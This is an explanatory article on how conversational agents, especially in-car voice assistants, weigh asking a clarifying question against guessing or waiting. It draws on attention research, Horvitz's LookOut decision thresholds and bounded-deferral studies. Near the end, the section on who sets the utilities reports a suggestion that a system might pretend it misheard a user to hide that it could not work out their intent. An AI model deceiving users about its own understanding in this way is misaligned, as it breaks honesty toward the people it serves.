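# When a conversational agent should ask, act or wait given the user's divided attention

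## The problem: an unclear request from a busy driver

A conversational agent, such as the voice assistant in a phone or car, is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. People often leave out something the agent needs, and the agent must then decide whether to find out what they meant. Answering a question takes a user at a desk a few seconds, but it also takes a driver's attention away from a task in which a lapse can injure someone. Work on this problem comes from the psychology of attention, road-safety experiments, the design of dialogue systems and, more recently, tests of agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

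Suppose a driver nearing a junction says "Take me to Bergheim", and the contact list has two people named Bergheim at different addresses. The agent can ask which one the driver means (a clarifying question). It can pick the more likely one, perhaps the one the driver visits most weekends, and start the route (a guess). Or it can wait to ask until the car is through the junction (a deferral).

Asking a question takes the driver's attention just when they have to watch for traffic and choose a lane. A correct guess causes the driver almost no trouble. After a wrong one, the driver has to notice the error, possibly some kilometres later, then cancel the route and start again, all while driving. Waiting leaves the driver free to deal with the junction, but the help comes too late if the routes to the two addresses split there. If they split ten kilometres further on, waiting does almost no harm.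 Decision theory provides a rule for weighing the three options, but someone still has to assign numbers to the distraction, errors and delays.

For the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) study *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Performance Evaluation*, Jenness, Boyle and colleagues (2016) rode along with 64 drivers who used the voice systems they already had, and analysed 499 spoken tasks. Nearly half of the tasks (242) included at least one error or detour. Navigation requests took an average of 33.3 seconds when nothing went wrong and 51.0 seconds overall. For every 100 navigation requests, the systems asked drivers to repeat or clarify something 37 times, read out lists of options 21 times and carried out the wrong task 32 times. A typical wrong task was calling Tom when the driver had asked for Mom. These systems are a decade old and most of their questions followed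 from misheard speech, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants, although the kinds of problem have not changed.

Drivers in that study disagreed about whether a system should check with them before it acted. Some found confirmations annoying. Several liked them before a phone call because they did not want to ring the wrong person, but one saw no need for them because she could end a wrong call with one button press. In 22 of the 499 tasks, the driver put up with a result that was not quite what they had requested, such as the wrong radio station. How much a wrong guess matters depends heavily on what the agent has done and how easily the driver can undo it.

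*The Effect of Speech Interface Accuracy on Driving Performance* (Kun, Paek and Medenica, 2007) compared wrong actions with failures to understand. Twenty people followed a car along a curvy simulated road while giving spoken commands to a police radio. The experimenters set the system to get either 89 or 44 percent of commands right. For ten participants, every failure was a wrong action, which they had to cancel before repeating the command. For the other ten, the system failed to understand, and they only had to repeat the command. Steering varied more at the lower accuracy, a sign of greater effort, but the kind of failure made no significant difference. Groups of ten are too small to rule one out. The participants also heard each mistake immediately and could cancel it with one word, whereas a driver heading to the wrong Bergheim may not notice the mistake for several minutes.

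### Why speech competes with driving

A spoken question can interfere with driving even though it leaves the driver's hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Psychologists have two main explanations.

According to multiple resource theory, people have several limited pools of mental capacity, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, separates the pools along four dimensions: the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action), the code (spatial or verbal), the sense (sight or hearing) and, within sight, focal vision for details such as text or ambient vision for movement and orientation. A spoken question about two people named Bergheim is verbal and uses hearing, while steering is spatial and uses sight, so the two interfere less than steering and reading a list on a screen.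 They still interfere, because listening to a question and watching traffic both need perception and thought. Wickens also gives a simple formula for predicting interference, which adds each task's demand score (0 if automatic, 1 if easy, 2 if difficult) to a conflict score from 0 to 4 for the dimensions on which the tasks overlap. If the question counts as easy, an empty straight road as automatic and a busy junction as difficult, total demand rises from 1 on the road to 3 at the junction for the same question. In a simulator test with nine combinations of road and task, a version of the formula accounted for 98 percent of the variance in drivers' responses to hazards. It predicted lane-keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their lane position at the expense of other things. Wickens offers the formula for comparing situations, and it does not determine how much interference is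 acceptable.

The idea of a central bottleneck is stricter. It holds that people can choose only one response at a time, so a second task that arrives while they are choosing a response to the first has to wait. This delay is known as the psychological refractory period. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, concluded that the bottleneck covers the choice of actions and probably also retrieval from memory. A driver needs both to answer "Which Bergheim?" Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central interference in driving*, tested the idea on braking in a simulator. Participants reported by hand or by voice how many times a signal had occurred, and braked when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. The closer together the two tasks came, the later people braked, even though braking is about as well practised as any action in driving. Wickens treats the bottleneck as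 a special case of multiple resources, in which the resource for selecting a response is very scarce. Asking a question through the loudspeaker instead of on the screen removes some of the conflict that multiple resource theory describes, but the driver still has to choose an answer, and only better timing keeps that choice away from the moment of braking.

It is unclear how much better the timing has to be. According to Asuako, Stojan and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking*, the bottleneck delay shrinks as the gap between the starts of the two tasks grows to about 0.4 seconds, then levels off. Yet Bock, Stojan and colleagues (2021), in *Distracting tasks have persisting effects on young and older drivers' braking performance*, found that distraction could affect braking for about 11.5 seconds. They attributed this to the earlier task's rules and goals, its "task set", remaining active after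 it ends. If so, switching between different extra tasks should make driving worse than repeating the same one, but Asuako and colleagues found that it did not. However, they measured speed and lane position over ten seconds, not braking, so the cause of the longer effect remains unsettled. A car at 50 km/h covers about 160 metres in 11.5 seconds. If the effect lasts as long after a short spoken exchange, an agent has to finish talking well before a junction to avoid affecting the driver's braking there.

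### Eyes, hands and thought

Visual-manual distraction comes from looking at or handling a device. *Road vehicles* (2016), an ISO standard, defines cognitive load as the demand that a task makes on "cognitive control", which covers planning, deciding, detecting errors and using information held in memory. Either can be high while the other is low. Watching a pedestrian for several seconds takes hardly any thought but is clearly dangerous, while a driver doing mental arithmetic may never look away from the road. Researchers dispute whether cognitive load by itself causes crashes.

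Voice systems usually produce some of both. Jenness and colleagues very rarely saw a driver complete a task without touching a control or looking at a display. If an agent shows the two Bergheim addresses on the dashboard while it asks its question, the driver doesn't have to remember them but does have to glance at the display. Laboratory tests in the same project suggested that visual feedback offset some of the cognitive load when the system recognised speech poorly.

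### Measuring the load

How well someone drives is an unreliable measure of their cognitive load. *Cognitive load in cyclists while navigating in traffic* (2025) reviews earlier studies, which found that load rises on city routes with many junctions, and that drivers under load brake later but can be better at keeping their lane. Researchers therefore measure load in other ways, and the standard method is the Detection Response Task (DRT).

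In one common version, the driver wears a small vibrating device on the collarbone (other versions use a red light) and a button on one finger. The device vibrates for up to one second and stops when the driver presses the button. The next signal starts three to five seconds after the start of the last, at random, so the driver cannot anticipate it. A press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after a signal starts counts as a hit. An earlier press is too quick to be a reaction, and a signal with no press in that window counts as a miss. Researchers then compare the miss rate and average response time with those from driving without the extra task. In *Vanishing point of attention*, a simulator study of ten students by Fredriksson, Yaici and colleagues (2026), response times rose from 318 milliseconds during silent driving to 511 during the hardest conversation, and the share of hits fell from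 93 to 60 percent. That conversation consisted of mental arithmetic and logic problems, which are much harder for a driver than picking one of two contacts.

Response times come only from hits, so when misses are common, the average is misleading because it leaves out the moments of heaviest load. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, read response times alongside miss rates because their drivers, on public roads, missed more than a fifth of the signals in every condition. The DRT also gives drivers an extra task. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, report that drivers' acceleration became less steady when they had to respond to the signals. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, writes that such tests suit high workloads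 better than low ones. A four-second clarifying exchange coincides with about one signal, so an experimenter needs many repetitions to detect the effect of a single short question. ISO warns that a poor DRT result does not translate directly into crash risk.

The NASA-TLX questionnaire measures how demanding people found a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Jenness and colleagues scored each scale from 0 to 100 and had drivers fill in the form after the drive, once for each type of task. Such ratings cover the whole task, so they cannot show whether the load came from the question, the junction or the wrong turn afterwards. They also depend on what people notice and admit. The drivers in that study gave mostly low to moderate ratings to systems that had gone wrong in nearly half of their tasks, and they tended to blame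 themselves for the errors. In the study by Fredriksson and colleagues, by contrast, the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with DRT response times, though the study had only ten participants and very large differences between the conditions.

Eye tracking measures visual distraction. Cameras record where the driver is looking, and researchers calculate the average length of a glance at the device and the total time with eyes off the road. NHTSA's guidelines for visual-manual systems set limits of two seconds for a glance and twelve seconds for the total. Monk and colleagues point out that a voice conversation lasting several minutes can exceed the twelve-second limit through many brief, harmless glances. Eye tracking also can't detect when a driver is looking straight ahead but thinking about something else.

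The measures can even give opposite results. When Jenness and colleagues made a voice system slower to respond or worse at recognising speech, drivers looked away from the road more, but their DRT response times improved. Judged by the DRT alone, the worse system would have seemed safer. ISO has since prepared a standard, *Road vehicles* (2025), that combines the DRT with a tracking exercise, the "box task", to cover visual-manual and cognitive demand together.

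### Clarifying questions and unprompted messages

In the Bergheim example, the driver spoke first, so a clarifying question differs from an unprompted message, such as a notice of an incoming text or an offer to find a cheaper petrol station. Much of the research on timing deals only with unprompted messages, and its results may not apply to clarifying questions.

An agent can often delay an unprompted message for a minute without the driver noticing, but a driver who has just said "Take me to Bergheim" is listening for a reply. Jenness and colleagues observed that drivers wanted immediate feedback and a clear sign of what the system was doing. Slower responses also came with extra glances, which suggests that drivers look at the system when they do not get that feedback. Deferring silently may therefore reduce cognitive load but add visual-manual distraction. A brief acknowledgement ("I'll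 check which one after the junction") might avoid that, though it gives the driver a few more words to take in.

The request is also weak evidence that the driver has attention to spare, since people can choose when to speak to the agent. But the driver chose that moment for a four-word command and may not have expected a question in return. Jenness and colleagues also found that the demands of driving sometimes changed considerably before an exchange was over. A human passenger would notice the change and stop talking, but Fredriksson and colleagues write that commercial in-car agents carry on as though the driver's capacity were always the same.

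A clarifying question can become almost like an unprompted message if the agent delays it long enough. Twenty seconds after the junction, the driver may be thinking about something else, and "Which Bergheim did you mean?" interrupts that thought and requires the driver to recall the request. Research on when to deliver messages is relevant to such a late question, but it helps much less with the first second or two after the driver speaks, when the agent must choose between asking, guessing and waiting.

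## The LookOut rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

In the late 1990s, researchers at Microsoft built LookOut, a prototype email assistant that had to make a similar choice with much less at stake. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, which ran on top of the Outlook mail and calendar program. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment for them to edit and save.

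If a message proposed lunch "tomorrow", LookOut worked out the date from the day the sender wrote it. When it could not determine a time, it displayed the most likely day, week or month. In one mode, an animated character made the offer aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If no reply came, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on the estimated probability, and it stayed longer if it detected the user saying "hmmm".

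The probability came from a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording. The team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut continued to train it during use by storing a message as another relevant example when someone opened the calendar within a set time after reading it.

### Two thresholds

Horvitz compares the three options by expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each option has two outcomes, because the user either wants help (with probability p) or does not (with probability 1 − p). For acting, the expected utility is:

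p × (utility of acting when the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user does not)

Horvitz draws the argument as a graph without numbers, so the utilities in this table are only illustrative.

| Option | Help wanted | Help unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |

Opening a calendar over a message the user is trying to read scores worst. Asking a question is less of a nuisance, but when the user wants help, asking is slightly worse than just helping.

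Each expected utility is a straight line against p, and the best option changes where two lines cross. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.33. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.1 + 0.9p, which gives p = 0.75. The system should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.75, and act when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, asking has an expected utility of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for doing nothing and 0.55 for acting.

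A system that could not ask would have a single threshold of about 0.53, where 1 − 0.8p = 0.1 + 0.9p. This threshold equals the loss from acting when the user does not want help (1 − 0.1 = 0.9) divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting when they do (1 − 0.2 = 0.8). The threshold therefore rises as the loss from an unwanted action grows.

### When only the question costs more

Suppose the user is busy and a question bothers them more than usual. Taking 0.25 off both utilities of asking lowers its expected utility to 0.45 + 0.1p. Asking then beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.61, and beats acting only when p is below 0.44. No value of p meets both conditions, so asking is never best, and the system acts when p is above about 0.53 and does nothing when it is below.

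When the user is busy, the system no longer asks if p is between 0.33 and 0.75. Instead, it does nothing when p is below 0.53 and acts when p is above 0.53. At p = 0.6 it opens the calendar, although the user doesn't want it four times in ten.

This happens because the system picks the best option available. Acting on a 60 percent guess is no better than before, but asking, which used to be the better option, has become worse. If a designer tries to spare busy people by raising only the penalty for asking, the agent will ask less and also act on weaker guesses.

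Whether the agent should act without asking more readily when the user is busy depends on what else changes. An unexpected calendar window takes attention, as a question does. If being busy lowers both utilities of acting by 0.25, the same amount as for asking, the threshold between asking and acting stays at 0.75. The threshold between doing nothing and asking still rises from 0.33 to 0.61, so the system interrupts less often but is no readier to act without asking. Horvitz also notes that the more deeply a user is concentrating on something else, the worse an unwanted action becomes, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold can fall when the user is rushed, because failing to help then does more harm.

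A wrong route takes up a driver's attention mostly after the first few seconds, so an agent that counts only those seconds will guess too often.

### Adding the option to wait

LookOut's offers could also come too early, while the user was still reading. To find a better moment, Horvitz's team recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve, which levelled off for long messages. Horvitz plots one user's data, with messages of up to about 2,500 bytes (roughly 400 words) and delays of no more than ten seconds. LookOut used a default curve from these studies to decide how long to delay its offers. It could also fit a curve to one person's habits, or wait a fixed time that the user chose.

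Message length is a convenient guide because the system can measure it, and people's attention tends to free up when they finish reading. An in-car agent has no guide this simple, because a driver's attention depends on traffic as well as the road ahead.

Horvitz suggests two ways to use a timing model. A designer can make the utilities change over time, so that the rule compares helping now with helping later, or can treat timing as a separate decision. The first suits a driver better because delay can itself cause harm.

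For the Bergheim request, it is easier to use penalties, so the option with the lowest expected penalty is best. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong destination, 4 for a question at the junction, 1 for a question after it, and 0.5 for the delay. If the agent's guess is 70 percent likely to be right, starting the route immediately has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Asking immediately has a penalty of 4. Waiting and then asking has a penalty of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent should wait. If it could not wait, it would guess, as it would under LookOut's rule with a busy user when only the penalty for a question is higher.

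If the two routes split at the junction and the penalty for waiting is 5 instead of 0.5, asking later carries a total penalty of 6, and the agent's best choice is to guess. With the other numbers unchanged, guessing is better than waiting once the penalty for delay exceeds 2. Guessing is also better with the original delay penalty of 0.5 if the guess is more than 85 percent likely to be right, because its expected penalty is then below the 1.5 for asking later.

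The figure of 0.5 also leaves out uncertainty about how long the wait will last. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this for office work in which one person answers questions from several AI agents. In each period, the person is free to answer with a fixed probability a, so the wait lasts 1/a periods on average. Suppose each ten-second period of waiting to ask about Bergheim carries a penalty of 0.25. If there is an even chance in each period that the road is quiet enough, the expected wait is two periods and the delay penalty is 0.5, as before. If the chance is one in ten, the delay penalty is 2.5 and the total penalty for asking later is 3.5, which is worse than guessing. The model treats each period as independent of the last, but a driver in a city centre may face one junction straight after another.

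In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent can search existing records for the answer while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. An in-car agent might find lunch with one of the Bergheims in the driver's calendar and never need to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, describes the "option value" of waiting, which is that a system can observe more before it commits itself. LookOut's basic equations don't include this benefit in the value of doing nothing. An agent that does include it also needs a limit on how long it will hold a message.

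### Actions that are easy to undo

The cost of 10 assumes that the driver travels some way towards the wrong address. If the driver hears the destination at once and can correct it with a word, a wrong guess might cost only 2. The expected cost of acting is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is lower than the 1.5 for waiting to ask. With these numbers, guessing is best whenever a mistake costs less than 5.

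Guessing can be worthwhile even if a correction takes as much attention as a question. Suppose correcting the route at the junction carries a loss of 4, the same as answering a question there. Acting still has an average loss of only 1.2, because the driver has to correct three guesses in ten but would have to answer every question. But if the driver catches only half of the wrong routes, the average loss from a mistake is 7 (4 when they catch it and 10 when they don't). The average loss from acting is then 2.1, so the agent should wait.

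Horvitz advises designers to limit the harm from poor guesses and to let people start or stop a service easily. LookOut followed this advice by keeping its appointment as a draft until the user saved it. Even when the guess was wrong, the calendar opened at roughly the right place. Horvitz also recommends doing less when the system is unsure, as LookOut did when it displayed a whole week instead of picking a day. In the Bergheim case, the agent could start along a road that leads to both addresses and wait to ask its question until shortly before the routes divide.

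*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents built on language models behave when users can easily correct them. Its method, REVOIR, compares the expected result of asking with that of acting. When the user can correct the agent, REVOIR counts what the agent would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting. In the experiment, agents received ambiguous factual questions. In one condition the agent's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. When users could make corrections, the number of questions REVOIR asked fell, and so did the total number of questions and corrections. Both numbers rose with every other method tested.

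A language model played the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with its judgements about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The result also concerns written answers, which a reader can reject with little harm. Actions such as starting a route or sending a message can be harder to undo, because the user may have already driven part of the route or the recipient may have already read the message.

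### Choosing which question to ask

LookOut only needed to find out whether the user wanted help. An agent with several possible questions can choose between them by their value of information, which is the expected improvement in its decision from learning the answer. In the Bergheim example, the agent's best choice without asking is a guess with an expected loss of 3. A correct answer would prevent any mistake, so it is worth 3. The question is therefore worth asking if the loss from asking it, including the delay, is 1.5, but not if it is 4.

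An answer has value only if it can change what the agent does. Suppose the driver's contact list has three Bergheims: Anna (probability 0.5), Ben (0.3) and Clara (0.2). A wrong guess carries a penalty of 10, or 1 if it confuses Ben with Clara, who live on the same street. If the agent guesses Anna without asking, the expected penalty is 5. If it asks "Do you mean Anna?" and hears "no", it can guess Ben with an expected penalty of 0.4, because there is a 40 percent chance that the driver meant Clara. Averaged over both answers, the expected penalty falls to 0.2, so the question is worth 4.8. A second question to separate Ben from Clara would save at most 0.4, which is less than the penalty for asking even on a quiet road, so the agent should stop asking even though it is still unsure whom the driver means. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty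 they remove, because these can favour a question whose answer makes no difference to the task.

Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, used value of information in the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype that handled front-desk requests at Microsoft. In their demonstration, a user starts a sentence twice before asking how to get to building 25. The system rates a shuttle request as most likely and a directions request as slightly less likely, but neither is probable enough to act on. It calculates that "directions" is the best word to check, so it says that it may have misheard and asks whether the user wants directions. It also increases the penalty for each further question about the same request, because several questions in a row irritate people far more than one.

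The system in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) looks only for the best next piece of evidence, because calculating the value of every possible sequence of questions takes too much computing. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, this shortcut can select the wrong question because it ignores the value of the questions that could follow. For instance, if an agent needs both a surname and a town to identify an address, neither question may look worthwhile alone. The shortcut probably does less harm in a car, where an agent should avoid asking a long series of questions anyway.

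### What the rule takes for granted

Both worked examples convert very different harms to numbers on one scale, so that the agent can add together a moment's inattention at a junction, a ten-minute detour and a short wait. Several systems make this conversion explicit. *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) describes a phone that decided whether to let calls ring during meetings. Users stated how many dollars they would pay to avoid a call in each situation, and what it would cost them if a given caller reached voicemail instead. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, defines the conversion rate as the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. People may be able to put a price on a ringing phone, but it is much harder to put one on a small chance of hitting a cyclist.

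The calculations also assume that a question gets a correct answer. If the agent mishears one reply in five, the expected loss from asking after the junction rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2, to 3.5, and guessing becomes the better choice. The older in-car systems in the study by Jenness and colleagues often misheard drivers. A reply may also come late or not at all. Scerri and colleagues (2002) point out in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that Horvitz's model omits this possibility, and that the choice is more complicated when the loss from waiting for a reply builds up quickly. LookOut's character did stop waiting after a time, but the equations don't include any loss from waiting.

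The rule treats p as known. In the email example, suppose the system estimates p at 0.8 and acts, but the true value is 0.6. Acting then scores 0.64, whereas asking would have scored 0.76. In the Bergheim example, an agent that wrongly believes its guess is 90 percent likely to be right will act when it should wait. Horvitz does not report how closely LookOut's probabilities matched the share of users who wanted help. If someone read an invitation and entered it in the calendar the next day, LookOut's learning method would count them as not having wanted help. Language-model agents have to estimate p for far more varied requests.

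### Who sets the utilities

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Microsoft's earlier Lumière system, the ancestor of the Office Assistant, also let users choose a probability threshold for help (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998, *The Lumiere Project*). A threshold is easier to set than six utilities, but it doesn't show the trade-off behind it. It also stays the same when the user's situation changes, unless someone adjusts it.

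Setting utilities for every situation takes more work. *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog* (Horvitz and Paek, 2001) describes DeepListener, an add-on, first applied to LookOut, that decided whether a speech system had understood well enough to act. DeepListener had five actions for five situations, so developers or users had to assign 25 utilities, which they could do by moving sliders between the best and worst outcomes. The two people who tried Bayesphone entered their costs in less than 15 minutes, but they needed about two hours to label past appointments so that the system could learn when they were interruptible.

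Bayesphone also used GPS to distinguish stop-and-go traffic from smooth highway driving, and had a separate interruption cost for each. Setting these costs in advance lets drivers consider them calmly instead of in the middle of a junction. However, a driver's own valuation leaves out the risk to passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. Drivers can also misjudge how much an interruption affects them, as the mild workload ratings in the study by Jenness and colleagues suggest.

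Utilities based only on what people say annoys them can favour an agent that misleads its users. Paek and Horvitz used a questionnaire to ask 104 people at Stanford to imagine making a request to a receptionist who didn't understand it. The respondents preferred being asked to repeat the request to being asked for more information. After further studies of this kind, Paek and Horvitz suggested that a system might sometimes do better to pretend that it had misheard, even when its real difficulty was working out what the person wanted.

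Some limits may belong outside the calculation. Tang and colleagues' system first rules out any action that the user has not authorised or that carries too great a risk of serious harm, and only then compares the remaining options. An agent that is 99 percent sure the driver wants to make a payment would still need permission to make it. A designer could likewise forbid an agent to speak during certain manoeuvres, regardless of how much the driver minds being interrupted.

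### Evidence that the rule helps

Horvitz's 1999 paper reports no controlled trial of LookOut. If the utilities and probabilities are right, choosing the option with the highest expected utility gives the best result on average, so the derivation doesn't need a trial. But it would take a trial to find out whether a real system's estimates are good enough for it to beat simpler designs, such as a help button or an assistant that always asks first. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of LookOut's usefulness came from its thresholds and how much from how easily people could ignore or edit its guesses.

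Later work by the same group did not settle the question. In 2001, Horvitz and Paek were still testing whether DeepListener did better than an ordinary speech-command system. Two members of the Bayesphone team used their prototype for four months and were satisfied with it overall, but Horvitz and colleagues had not formally evaluated it. LookOut appeared in a widely broadcast television commercial in 1998, and Microsoft Research, on its page for the paper, presents the commercial as showing Horvitz's hopes for future systems.

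Researchers have since compared approaches using language-model agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a rule based on value of information matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives on four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. In household-planning tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the simulated users' preferences, against 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions.

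These results support weighing the value of an answer against the burden of asking, at least when the researchers set that burden themselves. The results don't establish how much a question burdens a driver. In the Bergheim example, the agent waits because the burden of a question is 4 at the junction and only 1 after it, and those figures would have to come from measurements of people driving.

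## Holding messages until the user is free, from office software to smart glasses

Waiting to ask makes sense only if the user is likely to be free soon. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) measured how long office workers stay busy to see whether bounded deferral could work. Under this policy, the system holds a message until the user is free or a set time limit passes.

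When a message arrives, the system checks whether the user is busy. If the user is free, it delivers the message at once. Otherwise, it holds the message until the user becomes free or a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. The user knows in advance how long a message can be delayed.

### How long office workers stay busy

The largest of their studies covered 113 people at Microsoft, who had written rules for when a system should treat them as busy, based on which program they were using and whether anyone was talking near the computer. Over three working days, the software logged 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average. The great majority ended within one or two minutes.

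The average delay can be longer than the average busy spell, although Horvitz and colleagues treat these durations as an upper bound on the delay because a message can arrive partway through a spell. A message that arrives at a random time is more likely to land in a long spell than a short one, and the spells varied a lot (their standard deviation was 52 seconds). As a result, a message that arrives during a busy spell waits about 53 seconds on average. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly if a few spells are very long.

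The rules are also based on what people chose to call busy, which may not match how hard they were concentrating. Someone who had listed a programming tool as busy could count as free after clicking on another window. In a smaller study, two employees watched videos of themselves at work and labelled how disruptive an interruption would have been at each point. Periods with the most disruptive label lasted 21 seconds on average for one employee and 202 seconds for the other, so a limit on holding messages that suits the first would often expire while the second was still in such a period.

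### Setting the limit

To see how the limit might depend on urgency, Horvitz and colleagues took a week of email from two people, already sorted by urgency by an existing program, and compared the arrival times with logs of when each person was busy. A four-minute limit would have cut the number of alerts during busy periods from 80 to zero for one of them, a lead software developer, and from 20 to 4 for the other, a program manager. Limits of a little over one minute for high-urgency messages, three minutes for medium and four for low would still have kept all alerts out of the developer's busy periods.

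These limits reflect when the developer's messages happened to arrive. They don't account for how much harm a delay would do, and nobody in the study had to wait for their email. The team later built a tool with a separate limit for each level of urgency, which forecast how many interruptions per hour the user's settings would produce.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, show how to calculate a limit from the harm. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the loss from seeing the message after a delay of t, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy at that point. The expected cost of a limit t is:

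W(t) = g(t) × [c + f(t)] + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

The first part covers a user who is still busy at the limit and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The second covers a user who becomes free earlier, at time s, and suffers only the delay up to then. Differentiating W(t) shows that the system should keep waiting as long as one more second of delay does less harm than c multiplied by the chance that the user becomes free in that second.

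Suppose an interruption does 4 units of harm when the user is busy and none when they are free, and a busy user has a 2 percent chance of becoming free in any given second. Each extra second of waiting reduces the expected harm by 0.08 units. If the message loses less than 0.08 units of value per second, the system should hold it until the user is free, however long that takes. If it loses more, the system should deliver it immediately. When the rate of loss and the chance of becoming free are both constant, setting a maximum wait and then delivering the message is never better than the better of these two policies.

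A limit on how long a message is held is useful when a delay suddenly becomes more harmful. Suppose a reminder is for a meeting that starts in one minute, and missing the meeting does 10 units of harm. Delivering the reminder immediately does 4. If the system holds it for up to a minute and then delivers it regardless, there is a 30 percent chance that the user is still busy at the end, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. With no limit, the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The same calculation applies to the question about Bergheim if the two routes split in a minute. The limit depends on how quickly the message loses value, so an important message can have a long limit if it loses value slowly.

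A limit also makes sense if people who have been busy for a long time are less likely to become free soon. Someone who has been talking for five minutes may be in a meeting. Achloptas and Horvitz assume a constant chance of becoming free in their main worked case, but they were already developing policies for when that chance falls over time.

### Letting the user choose the moment

Bounded deferral leaves the timing to software. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) tested this kind of approach against three others. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times in different places to survive. Each trial of four and a half minutes also included 80 small matching tasks, in which participants picked the shape that matched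 by colour or by form. Each matching task hid the whole game, which kept running.

Every participant tried all four methods, and also each task on its own.

| Method | When the matching task appeared | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it arose | Quickest handling of matching tasks | Most matching and keying errors |
| Negotiated | After a brief flash, when the participant chose to open it | Most diplomats saved | Matching tasks done late or not at all |
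| Mediated | When few diplomats were in the air, or too many tasks had piled up | Few matching tasks left undone | No clear gain in diplomats saved over immediate |
| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches between tasks | Fewest diplomats saved |

Participants saved fewer diplomats with every method than when they played without interruptions. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is best overall, but that immediate delivery is better when small delays in dealing with the interruption matter a great deal.

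The mediated method is the closest to bounded deferral, but it did not save significantly more diplomats than immediate delivery, which shows how software can misjudge workload. The program measured workload by counting the diplomats in the air. While participants were matching shapes, the diplomats they couldn't see fell to the ground, so the screen was often empty when the game came back. The program treated an empty screen as low workload and sent the next few matching tasks immediately. A car system that judges workload by speed could make a similar mistake when a driver slows down because a question is difficult.

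Some participants using the negotiated method seemed to keep track of the hidden game in their heads and fitted single matching tasks into the gaps. Others let the matching tasks pile up until the game was quiet, then did them all at once and lost track of the diplomats. Seventeen of the 36 participants liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last. What people said beforehand about their skill at handling interruptions did not predict how well they did, but they tended to play best with the method they ranked highest afterward.

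### Waiting for a breakpoint

A system can also look for a breakpoint, a moment between two steps of a task, instead of waiting until the user is no longer busy. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, had 12 people plan routes on a map, edit documents and sort email. Earlier measurements of pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, had identified the points between steps where workload was lowest and highest. In the editing task, the best moment was between the last edit and saving, and the worst was between placing the cursor and typing the change.

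An experimenter watched each person's screen remotely and interrupted them with a news article, for which they had to choose a headline. People took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume their work after an interruption at the best moment, 5.66 seconds after one at a random moment, and 6.69 seconds after one at the worst moment. Random timing was almost as disruptive as deliberately bad timing, although the best moment was usually only a few seconds away. People were also least annoyed by interruptions at the best moments, but with 12 participants the differences in annoyance narrowly missed statistical significance.

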